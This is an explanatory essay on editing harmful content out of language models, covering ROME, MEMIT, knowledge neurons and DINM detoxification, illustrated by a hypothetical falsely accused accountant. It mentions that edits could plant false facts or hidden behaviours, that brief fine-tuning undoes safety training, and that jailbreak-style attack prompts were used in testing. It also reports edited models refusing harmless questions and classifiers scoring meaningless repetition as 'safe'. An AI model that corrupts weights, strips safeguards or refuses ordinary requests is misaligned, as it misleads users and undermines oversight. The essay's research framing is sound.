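# The ethics of editing harmful content out of language models

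## What it means to edit a model's knowledge

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is a group of techniques for changing what a trained language model outputs about one particular thing while leaving the rest of the model as it was. A language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. Along with useful information, that text contains falsehoods, insults, home addresses and recipes for poisons, and some of this stays in the model. Retraining a large model from scratch to remove one bad item is far too expensive, so around 2020 researchers started looking for ways to change the finished model instead.

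Editing began as a kind of bug-fixing, but it also lets whoever edits a model decide what answer every later user of that model will get. Those users usually cannot tell that anyone changed anything.

### How a fact gets into the weights

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine what it outputs. Even a modest model has several billion of them. Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, has the model predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more probable. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. No one writes facts into the weights directly. If many pages have "Paris" after "the capital of France is", the weights gradually shift so that "Paris" becomes very probable there.

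Models learn false statements in the same way as true ones. Suppose an accountant named Nora Velling once gave evidence for the prosecution at a fraud trial. Newspaper reports put her name near "fraud" and "convicted", a few careless blogs got the story backwards, and a model trained on all this now completes "A court convicted Nora Velling of" with "fraud", although no court ever convicted her of anything. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or, in this case, (Nora Velling, convicted of, fraud). The triple is their notation, and the model doesn't store facts in that form. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) preferred to speak of a model's beliefs rather than its knowledge, because on the traditional view knowledge has to be true and justified, and the model's statement about Velling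 is neither true nor justified.

To measure how much repetition a model needs to learn a fact, researchers invent facts, so that a correct answer can only come from the training text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), for example, uses made-up biographies. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) mixed invented facts into the training text of small models and found that accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment which suggests that repetition is needed because each exposure makes only a tiny update, which fades unless the fact appears again. For real facts, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency in the training text strongly predicts whether a model gets the fact right.

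How often a fact appears only partly determines whether a model learns it. In *LMEnt* (2025), models forgot some facts that occurred more than a thousand times and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer, so Velling cannot count on her obscurity to protect her. Varied wording also matters. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated sentence often gave answers that were only approximately right, and scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. Training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact cut that gap to 3 or 4 points. Training on a rumour that many people retell in their own words is probably closer to the second case.

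### Why there is no entry to delete

A database administrator would remove the Velling record by deleting its row, but a neural network has no rows. It stores facts implicitly in its weights, where nobody can easily read them, as De Cao, Aziz and Titov explain in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021).

Facts may still be concentrated in some parts of the model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP), which works on each word separately. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) summarises studies going back to 2021 which found that the feed-forward parts often behave like a mapping from keys to values. When they receive a pattern of activity that stands for "Nora Velling", they output associated content. This finding made editing look feasible, but later work has complicated the finding.

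Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, traced how two models of about eight billion weights complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activity in chosen layers with activity from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the output stayed "German", the model had not needed those layers. They repeated the test until they had a minimal set of layers that the model did need. For most facts, that set held several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative route to the same answer, longer and through deeper layers, so an edit that blocks one route to an answer such as "fraud" may leave another open.

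The form of the question also matters. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested models on the same facts using open questions, blanks to fill in, multiple choice and statements to verify. If a model drew on a single copy of each fact, any fact it could produce in one format should appear in every other format it had mastered. Across the saved stages of one model's training, the fact failed to appear when expected in 47.9% of the testable cases. The researchers also found small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in one model, disabling such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, while accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8%. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that an edit aimed at one format may leave the others intact. For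 example, the edited model could clear Velling when asked an open question but still choose "fraud" in a multiple-choice quiz.

Some evidence points the other way. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for single neurons (the small units that make up a layer) tied to one person or place, and found candidates in the early layers of all seven models it examined. Suppressing them stopped the model from recalling facts about that one entity, and the same neurons stayed relevant across nicknames, misspellings and other languages. But these neurons seem to give access to everything the model has stored about the entity. Switching off Velling's, if the model had any for her, would probably remove its knowledge of her profession as well as the fraud.

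The essay *A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts) sums up the distributed view as "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." That seems a little strong given the neuron results. It is safer to say that several partly separate sets of weights support a fact, some more concentrated than others, and that nobody yet knows how to list them all.

### Six kinds of harmful content

People want very different things out of a model:

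- false claims about people, such as Velling's conviction for fraud;
- private data, such as the home telephone number of someone who never published it;
- slurs and abuse, as when a model continues an online argument with an ethnic insult;
- stereotypes, as when a model makes every surgeon "he" and every nurse "she";
- dangerous know-how, such as working instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily;
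- disputed political or historical claims, such as a one-word answer to the question of which country Kashmir belongs to.

Only some of these fit the triple. The telephone number does, but it is true, so there is no correct object to replace it with, and a made-up number might belong to a stranger. An insult is a behaviour and asserts no particular fact. A stereotype shows up only over many outputs, each of which may be harmless alone. Instructions for a pathogen run to many steps, most of them ordinary microbiology. The claim about Kashmir fits the format, but people disagree about what the new object should be. How easily an edit can express a change is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone should make it.

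### Editing and its alternatives

In their survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write an edit as (s, r, o → o*). The subject s and relation r stay the same, and a new object o* replaces the old object o. For Velling, the edit might be (Nora Velling, convicted of, fraud → no offence). Factual editing in the strict sense changes a few weights so that the new object becomes the most probable answer. The survey also covers methods that leave the original weights alone and store corrections in an external memory, but the problems with deletion and side effects arise mainly with editing in the strict sense.

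Developers have options other than editing. Retraining means cleaning the text collection and training the model again from scratch. This is the most thorough option and the most expensive. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a small set of new examples. It costs much less, but ordinary fine-tuning does not confine the change to one fact, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model can lose valuable knowledge. Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge, whereas an edit supplies a different answer.

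In refusal training, developers train a model to decline certain requests, such as questions about the criminal records of private people. The weights can still link Velling to fraud even when the model refuses to answer. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks some of it before the user sees it. It doesn't change the weights, so anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the filter. Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question, for example the trial record, and adds them to the model's input. These documents can supply the truth about Velling, but the old association remains in the weights and can still affect the answer when the search finds nothing.

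### Success, generality and locality

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues explain the usual tests of an edit in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021). Their example is a model from 2019 that still names Theresa May as British prime minister after Boris Johnson has taken over. The edit succeeds on its target if the model now answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson". It has generality if the model gives the same answer to "Who is the UK PM?", and locality if its answer to a question about Lionel Messi's team doesn't change.

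Later papers, such as *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), turn these into averages. Write f(x) for the original model's answer to a question x, f*(x) for the edited model's answer, and y* for the answer that the editor wants. Then:

- success is the share of edited questions x for which f*(x) = y*;
- generality is the share of rewordings x′ for which f*(x′) = y*;
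- locality is the share of unrelated questions u for which f*(u) = f(u).

A method can do perfectly on one of these and badly on another. De Cao and colleagues showed this with ordinary fine-tuning on small models. When they fine-tuned only the first layer of a fact-checking model, the target changed every time and over 99% of other predictions stayed the same, but the change carried over to only 42% of paraphrases (they call this property "consistency"). When they fine-tuned every layer of a question-answering model, the change carried over to about 98% of paraphrases, but the model kept only 68% of its other answers. Their own method trained a second network to propose the weight changes. On question answering, it changed the target answer about 95% of the time, carried the change over to between 86% and 92% of paraphrases, and preserved almost 99% of other answers.

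These definitions are incomplete. Locality compares the edited model with the original, not with the truth, so a model that keeps all its old mistakes gets a perfect locality score. Success depends only on the top answer, and Hase and colleagues point out that this ignores shifts in the underlying probabilities. After a "successful" edit, "fraud" could still be the second most probable word to follow Velling's name, and a chatbot that samples its words by probability would sometimes produce it. None of the three measures covers the edit's implications, such as whether the model also stops supplying details of a prison sentence that Velling never served.

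### The ethical question in 2021

The researchers who built the early tools saw that editing could help or harm. De Cao and colleagues wrote that it could reduce harm by letting developers correct a model once they discover a problem, but that malicious agents might also use it to insert false knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that an editor could curb bad behaviour or make it worse "depending on who is wielding it", and warned that even the maintainers of a deployed model could build hidden behaviours into it. Hase and colleagues hoped that people would use these methods to update "undesirable moral, social, and factual beliefs", but said it was unclear whether anyone could separate the capacity to correct a model from the capacity to corrupt it.

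That last worry has some force because an editor takes in a question, the model's current answer and the wanted answer, and its computation doesn't depend on whether the wanted answer is true. In the fact-checking experiments of De Cao and colleagues, the wanted answer was often false. They flipped the model's verdict, so wherever the model had been right, a successful edit made it wrong. Hase and colleagues thought this a poor test and measured the difference on a set of questions. Changing a model's answer to another that it was already fairly likely to give worked 97.4% of the time, and changing it to the correct answer worked 94.5% of the time. The gap is small and the models were tiny by present standards, but it means the early results overstated how well the tools could repair a model as opposed to merely changing it.

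The hope of editing moral and social beliefs also goes well beyond fixing errors. Court records can show whether Velling was convicted, but no such record exists for checking a moral belief. A developer who sets out to correct one has already decided whose morality counts as correct.

Velling only wants the false answer gone. Before anyone edits the model for her, they need to know whether the edit will remove the answer permanently, however the question is worded, and what else in the model it will change. Someone also has to decide who may order an edit, since a real fraudster could use the same operation to remove his conviction from the model.

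## How a single fact is rewritten, and the case for doing it

The best-known way to change one fact in a language model is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer. The formula for the change is short enough to work through by hand, and it makes it fairly easy to see why an edit about one person can disturb what the model outputs about another.

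### Finding a layer to edit

Meng and colleagues used a procedure they call causal tracing to find which parts of a model matter when it recalls a fact. They ran the same sentence three times through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. In the first run, the model was given "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicted "Seattle", while the researchers recorded the activity at every word in every layer. In the second, they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original activity at one word in one layer. If "Seattle" became more probable again, the activity there carried information needed for the prediction.

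Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at the last word of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that word, the feed-forward parts contributed 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention parts. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties as the model processes the last word of the name, and that attention later copies those properties to the position where the model produces the answer.

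Meng and colleagues then tried edits at every layer, and the edits carried over to rewordings best at around layer 18. This shows that someone can write a fact into layer 18, but not that the model stored the old fact there. They conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact equally well. The alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues traced suggest that a model can often reach the same answer in more than one way.

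### Key, value and update

The chosen layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. ROME treats W as a store of key-value pairs. The key k is a list of numbers that represents a subject. Multiplying it by W gives the value Wk, another list of numbers, which holds the information the model retrieves about that subject. To clear Nora Velling, ROME adds one new pair in three steps.

1. It finds her key, k*. The program feeds the model 50 short random openings, each followed by "Nora Velling", records what reaches W at the last word of her name, and takes the average.
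2. It finds the new value, v*. The weights stay fixed while the program searches for an output of this layer that makes "no offence" as probable as possible after "A court convicted Nora Velling of". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Nora Velling is a", so that she remains an accountant.
3. It changes W so that k* produces exactly v*, while the outputs for the keys already in the store change as little as possible overall.

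The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

v* − Wk* is the gap between the output the editor wants and the output the layer gives now. C is the "uncentred covariance" of the stored keys, which is found by multiplying each key by itself to get a table of products and then adding up the tables. It is large in directions that many stored keys share. Nobody has a list of the keys a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, which is where the method gets its name.

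With a little algebra, the same formula gives the effect on any other key k. Its output moves by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Every other subject therefore receives a fraction of Velling's change that depends on how much its key overlaps with hers, measured using C. A subject's output stays the same only if the keys don't overlap.

### A worked example

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Let the first number in a value stand for "fraud" and the second for "no offence". Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. Velling's key is (1, 0), so the layer currently outputs (1, 0), which is pure "fraud". The editor wants it to output (0, 1), which is pure "no offence".

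The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the divisor is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying Λ by the row (1, 0) and adding the result to W gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The store also has entries for two other people. A dentist with no criminal record has the key (0, 1). Norah Welling, whom a court did convict of fraud, has a similar name and appears in similar articles, so her key is (0.8, 0.6).

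| Person | Key | Output before | After, with C the identity | After, with nine copies of Welling's key in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velling | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dentist | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.02, −0.02) |
| Welling | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.61, 0.79) |

When C is the identity matrix, the edit produces the right output for Velling and leaves the dentist's output unchanged. But Welling's key overlaps with Velling's by 0.8, so her output gets 80% of the same change, and her real conviction disappears from it.

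C is meant to limit this kind of damage. Suppose the store holds the keys of Velling and the dentist once each, and Welling's nine times because the newspapers wrote about her so much. C then has the rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24), and Welling receives only 19% of the change. But the edit now labels the dentist a fraudster, which the simpler edit did not do.

That result is so bad partly because two dimensions leave no other direction for the change. With thousands of dimensions there is much more room. Still, the formula disturbs rare keys more so that it can disturb common ones less, and "common" here means common in Wikipedia. The arithmetic therefore gives some reason to expect worse results for people who never appear there, though whether this happens in practice has to be tested.

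### How well ROME works

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. They chose falsehoods because a true answer might already be fairly probable, which would make the edit look better than it was. On 7,500 of these records, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer to the old one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model preferred the old answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the target statement but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

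These are good results, though an edit counts as a "success" here if the new answer is simply more probable than the old one. The longer outputs are less reassuring. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims with no basis in evidence. A model that no longer says Velling was convicted of fraud might produce some other false explanation for why she was in court.

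A ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "A court convicted Nora Velling of" does not change how it completes "The accountant whom the court convicted was", so correcting both takes two edits. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale training.

### Many facts at once

Repeated ROME edits interfere with one another. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues made 10,000 of them in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Only 21% of the new facts held, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27% to 0.9%. Their own method, MEMIT, writes all the facts in one batch. If K₁ holds the new keys, R holds the gaps between wanted and current outputs, and C₀ is a weighted version of C, the change to a layer is

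Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new key to produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between fitting new facts and preserving old ones. In the two-dimensional example, if C₀ is the identity matrix, MEMIT's formula would move Velling's output to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between "fraud" and "no offence". A larger C₀ would move it less.

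MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). The change to the first layer is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the model's current internal state and one that would produce the new fact. The next change is meant to close a fifth of what remains, and so on, with the gap remeasured after each layer. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited facts and 89.7% of rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, almost the same as before the edits.

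The method requires a list of requests that don't contradict each other. If Velling asks for "no offence" and someone else asks for "fraud", a person has to resolve the conflict before the program can run.

### Erasing instead of replacing

ROME and MEMIT always need a new answer, and there isn't a good one for a private telephone number. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues tried something closer to deletion. They worked with BERT, an early model that fills in blanks. They raised the activity of each neuron in the feed-forward layers in steps from zero to its normal level, and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded. They kept the neurons that mattered across most rewordings of a fact, about four per fact on average.

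Setting those neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. A 29% cut would lower a probability of 0.80 to about 0.57, so the model would still give the right answer and the fact would not be erased. In a case study, Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by directly changing the weights attached to the relevant neurons. They describe the results of this "knowledge surgery" as promising, with a moderate influence on other knowledge.

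Erasing a whole relation is blunt but sometimes acceptable. A developer might be happy for a model to lose everybody's home telephone number, but nobody would want it to lose every criminal conviction to help Velling. Knowledge neurons also seem to work poorly for replacing facts. When Meng and colleagues tried them on GPT-2 XL in their ROME experiments, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 28.7% of cases, against 22.2% with no edit.

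### What an edit costs

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits take about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model, or roughly one to three seconds per fact. In *MetaKE* (2026), 100 MEMIT edits on a single data-centre graphics processor took about 5 minutes on GPT-J and 6 to 11.5 minutes on LLaMA3. *ROSE* (2026) reports 1.3 to 1.7 seconds per edit on a consumer graphics card, for a 7-billion-weight model that handles images and text.

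Such figures can leave out preparation time. *LOKI* (2026), whose own method takes 17.6 seconds per edit, notes that its runtimes for MEMIT and AlphaEdit (a later relative of MEMIT) exclude the one-time estimation of C. *FisherEdit* (2026) measured AlphaEdit's preparation at 10.8 hours, after which 100 edits took 196 seconds. The paper's own method needed 17.7 minutes of preparation and 213 seconds per 100 edits. A developer using AlphaEdit to correct only the statement about Velling could therefore spend more than a working day on preparation and a few seconds on the edit, though the same preparation would serve for later edits.

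*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops the slow search for v* and calculates the weight change in one step, using running averages over past edits in place of the Wikipedia statistics. *More Edits, More Stable* offers a theory of why those averages keep long series of edits stable. The project page of EasyEdit, a software toolkit for model editing, advertises 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-weight model "in just 5 minutes" with this method, which would be about 67 edits a second. The UltraEdit paper is less specific, claiming more than seven times the speed of the previous best method, on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and up to two million edits.

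Fast edits don't always work. On one standard question set, UltraEdit scored between 82% and 90% on three models when the test compared the model's top prediction with the wanted answer, but between 24% and 53% when another language model judged the written answers. The judge was told to fail any answer that contradicted the target or kept repeating itself, so an edited model could presumably start with the right words and still fail. The lower figures matter more to Velling, because people who ask a chatbot about her read the whole answer.

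These figures also leave out the work of finding out what is true. Gu and colleagues took their two million facts from Wikidata, an open database, had a language model write the questions, and spot-checked a random sample. About 45% of the facts concern people. One of the few examples they print gives a person's "correct" birthplace as "kuwet". Confirming that no court ever convicted Velling requires looking up court records, and faster editing doesn't speed that up.

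### The argument from cheapness

The case for editing goes something like this:

1. The model keeps repeating a harmful falsehood to anyone who asks.
2. Retraining it would be slow and very expensive.
3. An edit is cheap and changes almost nothing else.
4. So whoever can make the edit should make it.

Much of this holds for a single, well-documented error. The harm to Velling does continue for as long as the model runs. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues write in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That* (2024) that researchers proposed editing because retraining is expensive. Even with ten hours of preparation, an edit costs very little by comparison.

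The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an edit "changes almost nothing else". This roughly fits a single ROME edit, judging by the small drop for similar subjects, but it fits a long series of edits much less well. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that the model's recall of similar facts got steadily worse as ROME or MEMIT edits accumulated. Halevy and colleagues found that edits about one person could lower a model's confidence in true facts about others. A developer who accepts the argument for Velling has to accept it for everyone in her position, and could soon be making thousands of edits.

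The argument is also incomplete because it compares editing only with retraining, and a developer who has just received Velling's complaint has several other options. If one of them stops the harm equally well with less risk, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if every premise is true.

### Filters, refusals and retrieval

An output filter could block any answer that puts Velling's name next to a crime. The developer could switch it on the same day, and switch it off if it blocked the wrong answers, without changing the model's weights. This looks like the better first response for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. The filter is crude and might also block a correct statement that Velling gave evidence at a fraud trial. But users can see that something is missing, whereas an edited model gives them a fluent answer with no sign that anyone intervened.

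Refusal training is a worse fit for the accountant, because people may suspect she has something to hide if a chatbot discusses everyone's career except hers. Refusal training is also easy to undo when outsiders have the model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to make safety training resist tampering and reports that a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo these safeguards.

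Retrieval and external memories can supply the true answer rather than no answer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such methods with weight edits and found that external corrections are quick to add but slow down each answer, while weight edits take longer to make but add no delay afterwards. For one correction the delay hardly matters. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) found that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all lowered the model's scores on general tests, while methods that kept corrections in a separate memory barely changed them. But retrieval depends on the quality of the documents it finds. If the search brings up one of the careless blogs, the model will read the accusation again, and an edit to its weights might not help much either.

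The main advantage of editing an open-weight model is that the edit is part of the weights people download, while filters and external memories are not. This applies only to copies downloaded after the edit, because nobody can recall earlier ones.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the most thorough alternative, keeping the harmful text out of training. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without documents about dual-use biology (biology useful for both medicine and weapons). A keyword search cleared more than 90% of documents without further review. In one version of the filter, a small classifier then examined documents that contained at least two suspect terms. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

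The filtered models resisted tampering through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, that is more than ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. But the models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

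This makes editing look like the wrong tool for dangerous know-how, because the knowledge is spread over many facts and an edit to one triple would barely hinder determined attackers. Editing seems better suited than filtering to Velling's case. A filter could easily find documents that contain her name and the word "fraud", but it would remove accurate trial reports along with careless blogs, and it can't help until the developer trains another model.

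Developers regularly train new models anyway, though, and filtering the data adds little to the cost of a run. They can therefore edit the current model to correct an error and filter the training data to stop the next model from learning it. Without the filter, the next model may well relearn the fraud story, and Velling would have to complain again.

### Where the argument is strongest

Gu and colleagues describe UltraEdit as practical for real-world deployment, but they name no product that uses it. The benchmark results show that editing is feasible in research, but they don't show that any developer has found it the best way to handle complaints like Velling's.

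The argument that editing takes little compute is strongest when a developer is about to release an open-weight model, knows of a few false statements in it, and can document the truth. Filters aren't part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Retraining would be excessive for a handful of facts, and the edits are few enough for the developer to check each one. The argument is weaker for a hosted chatbot, because a filter can stop the harm while someone investigates.

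Even in the best case, an edit is justified only if the person making it has good grounds for the correction and the standing to make it. Low cost is not enough, since people who have neither can also run an edit on a consumer graphics card. The argument also covers only harms that ROME can address. ROME needs a subject whose key it can look up and an answer it can write in, and an ethnic insult in the middle of an online quarrel has neither.

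## Editing out offensive output and moral judgements

Suppose a chatbot joins a quarrel between football fans and calls one of them an ethnic slur. ROME can't correct this, because a slur has no fixed subject and no single right answer to replace it. A civil reply could disagree politely, change the topic or decline to go on, in thousands of wordings. Making the slur less probable wouldn't solve the problem either, because a model can abuse someone in ordinary words, and a historian may have good reason to ask for a quotation that contains the slur.

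Detoxification means changing a model so that it produces less offensive or dangerous text. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left ROME and MEMIT out of their experiments because both need an explicit entity to edit. They argue that the harm in a response comes from the meaning of the whole passage, whereas earlier attempts to detoxify models by editing mostly weakened neurons linked to particular words. Their method, Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM), compares whole responses instead.

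### A refusal as the right answer

DINM needs an example of a bad response and a good one. Wang and colleagues built a collection of these called SafeEdit. GPT-4 wrote 540 harmful questions, 60 in each of nine categories such as offensiveness, bias, privacy and illegal acts. The researchers combined the questions with 48 attack prompts, passages meant to get a model past its safety training, for example by asking it to play a character. An older OpenAI model wrote the unsafe responses, and GPT-4 wrote the safe ones after being told to apologise, decline and explain why.

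So DINM gets a single right answer by making refusal the correct response. This suits a request for help with a fraud but is a poor fit for the football quarrel, where the user may have asked for nothing harmful and the model only needed to be civil. The "political" category is even stranger because it describes a topic rather than a harm, covering responsiveness to political views, politicians and policy decisions. Who should define these categories is a separate problem, but DINM pushes a model towards refusal however they are defined.

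### How DINM changes the weights

DINM starts from one harmful prompt, one safe response and one unsafe response.

1. The program runs both responses through the model and records the hidden state after each layer, which is the list of numbers that the layer passes on. It picks the layer ℓ where the two lists are furthest apart, that is, where ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖ is largest.
2. It freezes all the weights except one matrix in that layer, the one that produces the output of the feed-forward part. ROME changes the same kind of matrix.
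3. It adjusts this matrix in a few small steps (ten for LLaMA2-7B-Chat). Each step is meant to lower a total made up of two losses, which are measures of how far the model is from what the editor wants.

The edit loss is

L_e = −log P(Y_safe | X)

where X is the harmful prompt and Y_safe is the safe response. This loss is large when the model makes the safe response improbable, so lowering it protects the people whom an unsafe answer would harm. The constraint loss is

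L_c = KL(P_edited(· | q) ‖ P_original(· | q))

where q is an ordinary question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Keeping it low protects people who ask ordinary questions. The total is c·L_e + L_c, with c set to 0.1 for LLaMA2.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between the two losses. The original model gives the safe response a probability of 0.01, and it answers q correctly with probability 0.9 and incorrectly with probability 0.1. The edit loss is 4.6, the constraint loss is 0 and the total is 0.46. If an edit raises the probability of the safe response to 0.9 and lowers that of the right answer to q only to 0.8, the total falls to about 0.05. If the same edit lowered the probability of the right answer to 0.5, the total would be about 0.52, worse than with no edit.

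The constraint, which covers one ordinary question per edit, had very little effect. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the models' defences stayed about as good as before. LLaMA2's score on general questions rose slightly, from 53.37 to 54.75, and Mistral-7B's fell from 47.53 to 46.05. The choice of layer mattered much more. With a randomly chosen layer, the average defence rate fell from 96.55% to 67.88% on Mistral-7B and from 88.59% to 80.26% on LLaMA2.

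### What DINM achieved in 2024

A detoxified model should refuse more than the one prompt used to edit it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each edited model on the harmful question alone, the same question with a different attack prompt, a different question with the same attack prompt, and a different question with a different attack prompt. A trained classifier, about 97% accurate on human-labelled answers, judged whether each response was safe. Editing raised the average share of safe responses across the four tests from 43.51% to 86.74% for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and from 47.30% to 96.84% for Mistral-7B.

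It is remarkable that each of these gains came from a single example. An edit aimed at insults could also make the model refuse questions about physical harm. A ROME edit that spread like this would fail on locality, for example if clearing Velling also cleared every other person in the newspapers. The spread across categories suggests that DINM makes the model more inclined to refuse in general, rather than removing one item from it.

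Some of DINM's gains came from a fixed instruction it adds to the end of every user's message, telling the model to answer reasonable requests correctly. Averaged over the original prompt and the four variations, this instruction alone raised the share of safe responses from about 44% to 65% on LLaMA2 and from about 46% to 72% on Mistral. The weight change alone raised the figures to 82% and 80%, and the two together raised them to 89% and 97%. A developer could therefore get a good part of the benefit without editing the weights, though the instruction is easy to delete.

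The edits also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Mistral's score for answering general questions fell from 51.24 to 47.53, and its score for summarising articles fell from 16.43 to 13.01, a drop of about a fifth. LLaMA2's scores fell less, from 55.15 to 53.37 for questions and from 22.29 to 20.22 for summaries. Wang and colleagues traced part of the loss to needless refusals. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, an edited model would usually apologise and reply that it had no opinions.

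In the same study, conventional training did much more damage to Mistral than editing did. On a separate test set, supervised fine-tuning (training on safe answers) cut its score on general questions to 10.25, and direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) cut it to 6.12. DINM left it at 42.88 and gave the best defence of the three. On LLaMA2, the methods' scores on general questions were much closer. This is fairly good evidence that editing was worth pursuing in 2024, at least if the safe responses really were refusals.

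Wang and colleagues also hoped that DINM would erase the source of the harmful text rather than steer around it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates how toxic a set of weights is. DINM lowered the estimate for the edited region of Mistral by 2.72%. The two conventional methods hardly changed it and instead shifted the activity flowing into that region. They call this explanation hypothetical. A fall of under 3% seems weak evidence of erasure, given how much the model's visible behaviour had changed.

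### Meaningless text that counts as safe

A safety classifier checks whether a response is harmful, but not whether it makes sense. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an edited model that responds to a harmful request with "Car. Car. Car." The classifier marks this as safe, and strictly speaking it is, but the model hasn't refused the request. Dong and colleagues use the term pseudo-detoxification for an apparent fall in harmful output that occurs because the edited model produces meaningless text.

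They applied DINM to six models of seven or eight billion weights, using the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and number of steps that Wang and colleagues had used for LLaMA2, and tested each model on 50 harmful prompts. Unsafe responses almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition. The program that detected repetition flagged only extreme cases, such as one word filling most of the response, so it would have missed milder nonsense.

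This makes it hard to know what the 96.84% figure for Mistral in 2024 measured. Wang and colleagues reported that DINM tended to repeat sentences, and Mistral's fluency score fell from 5.34 to 4.58 in their tests. The decline is clear but probably not a total collapse, so some of the safe responses were presumably proper refusals, though the published averages don't show how many.

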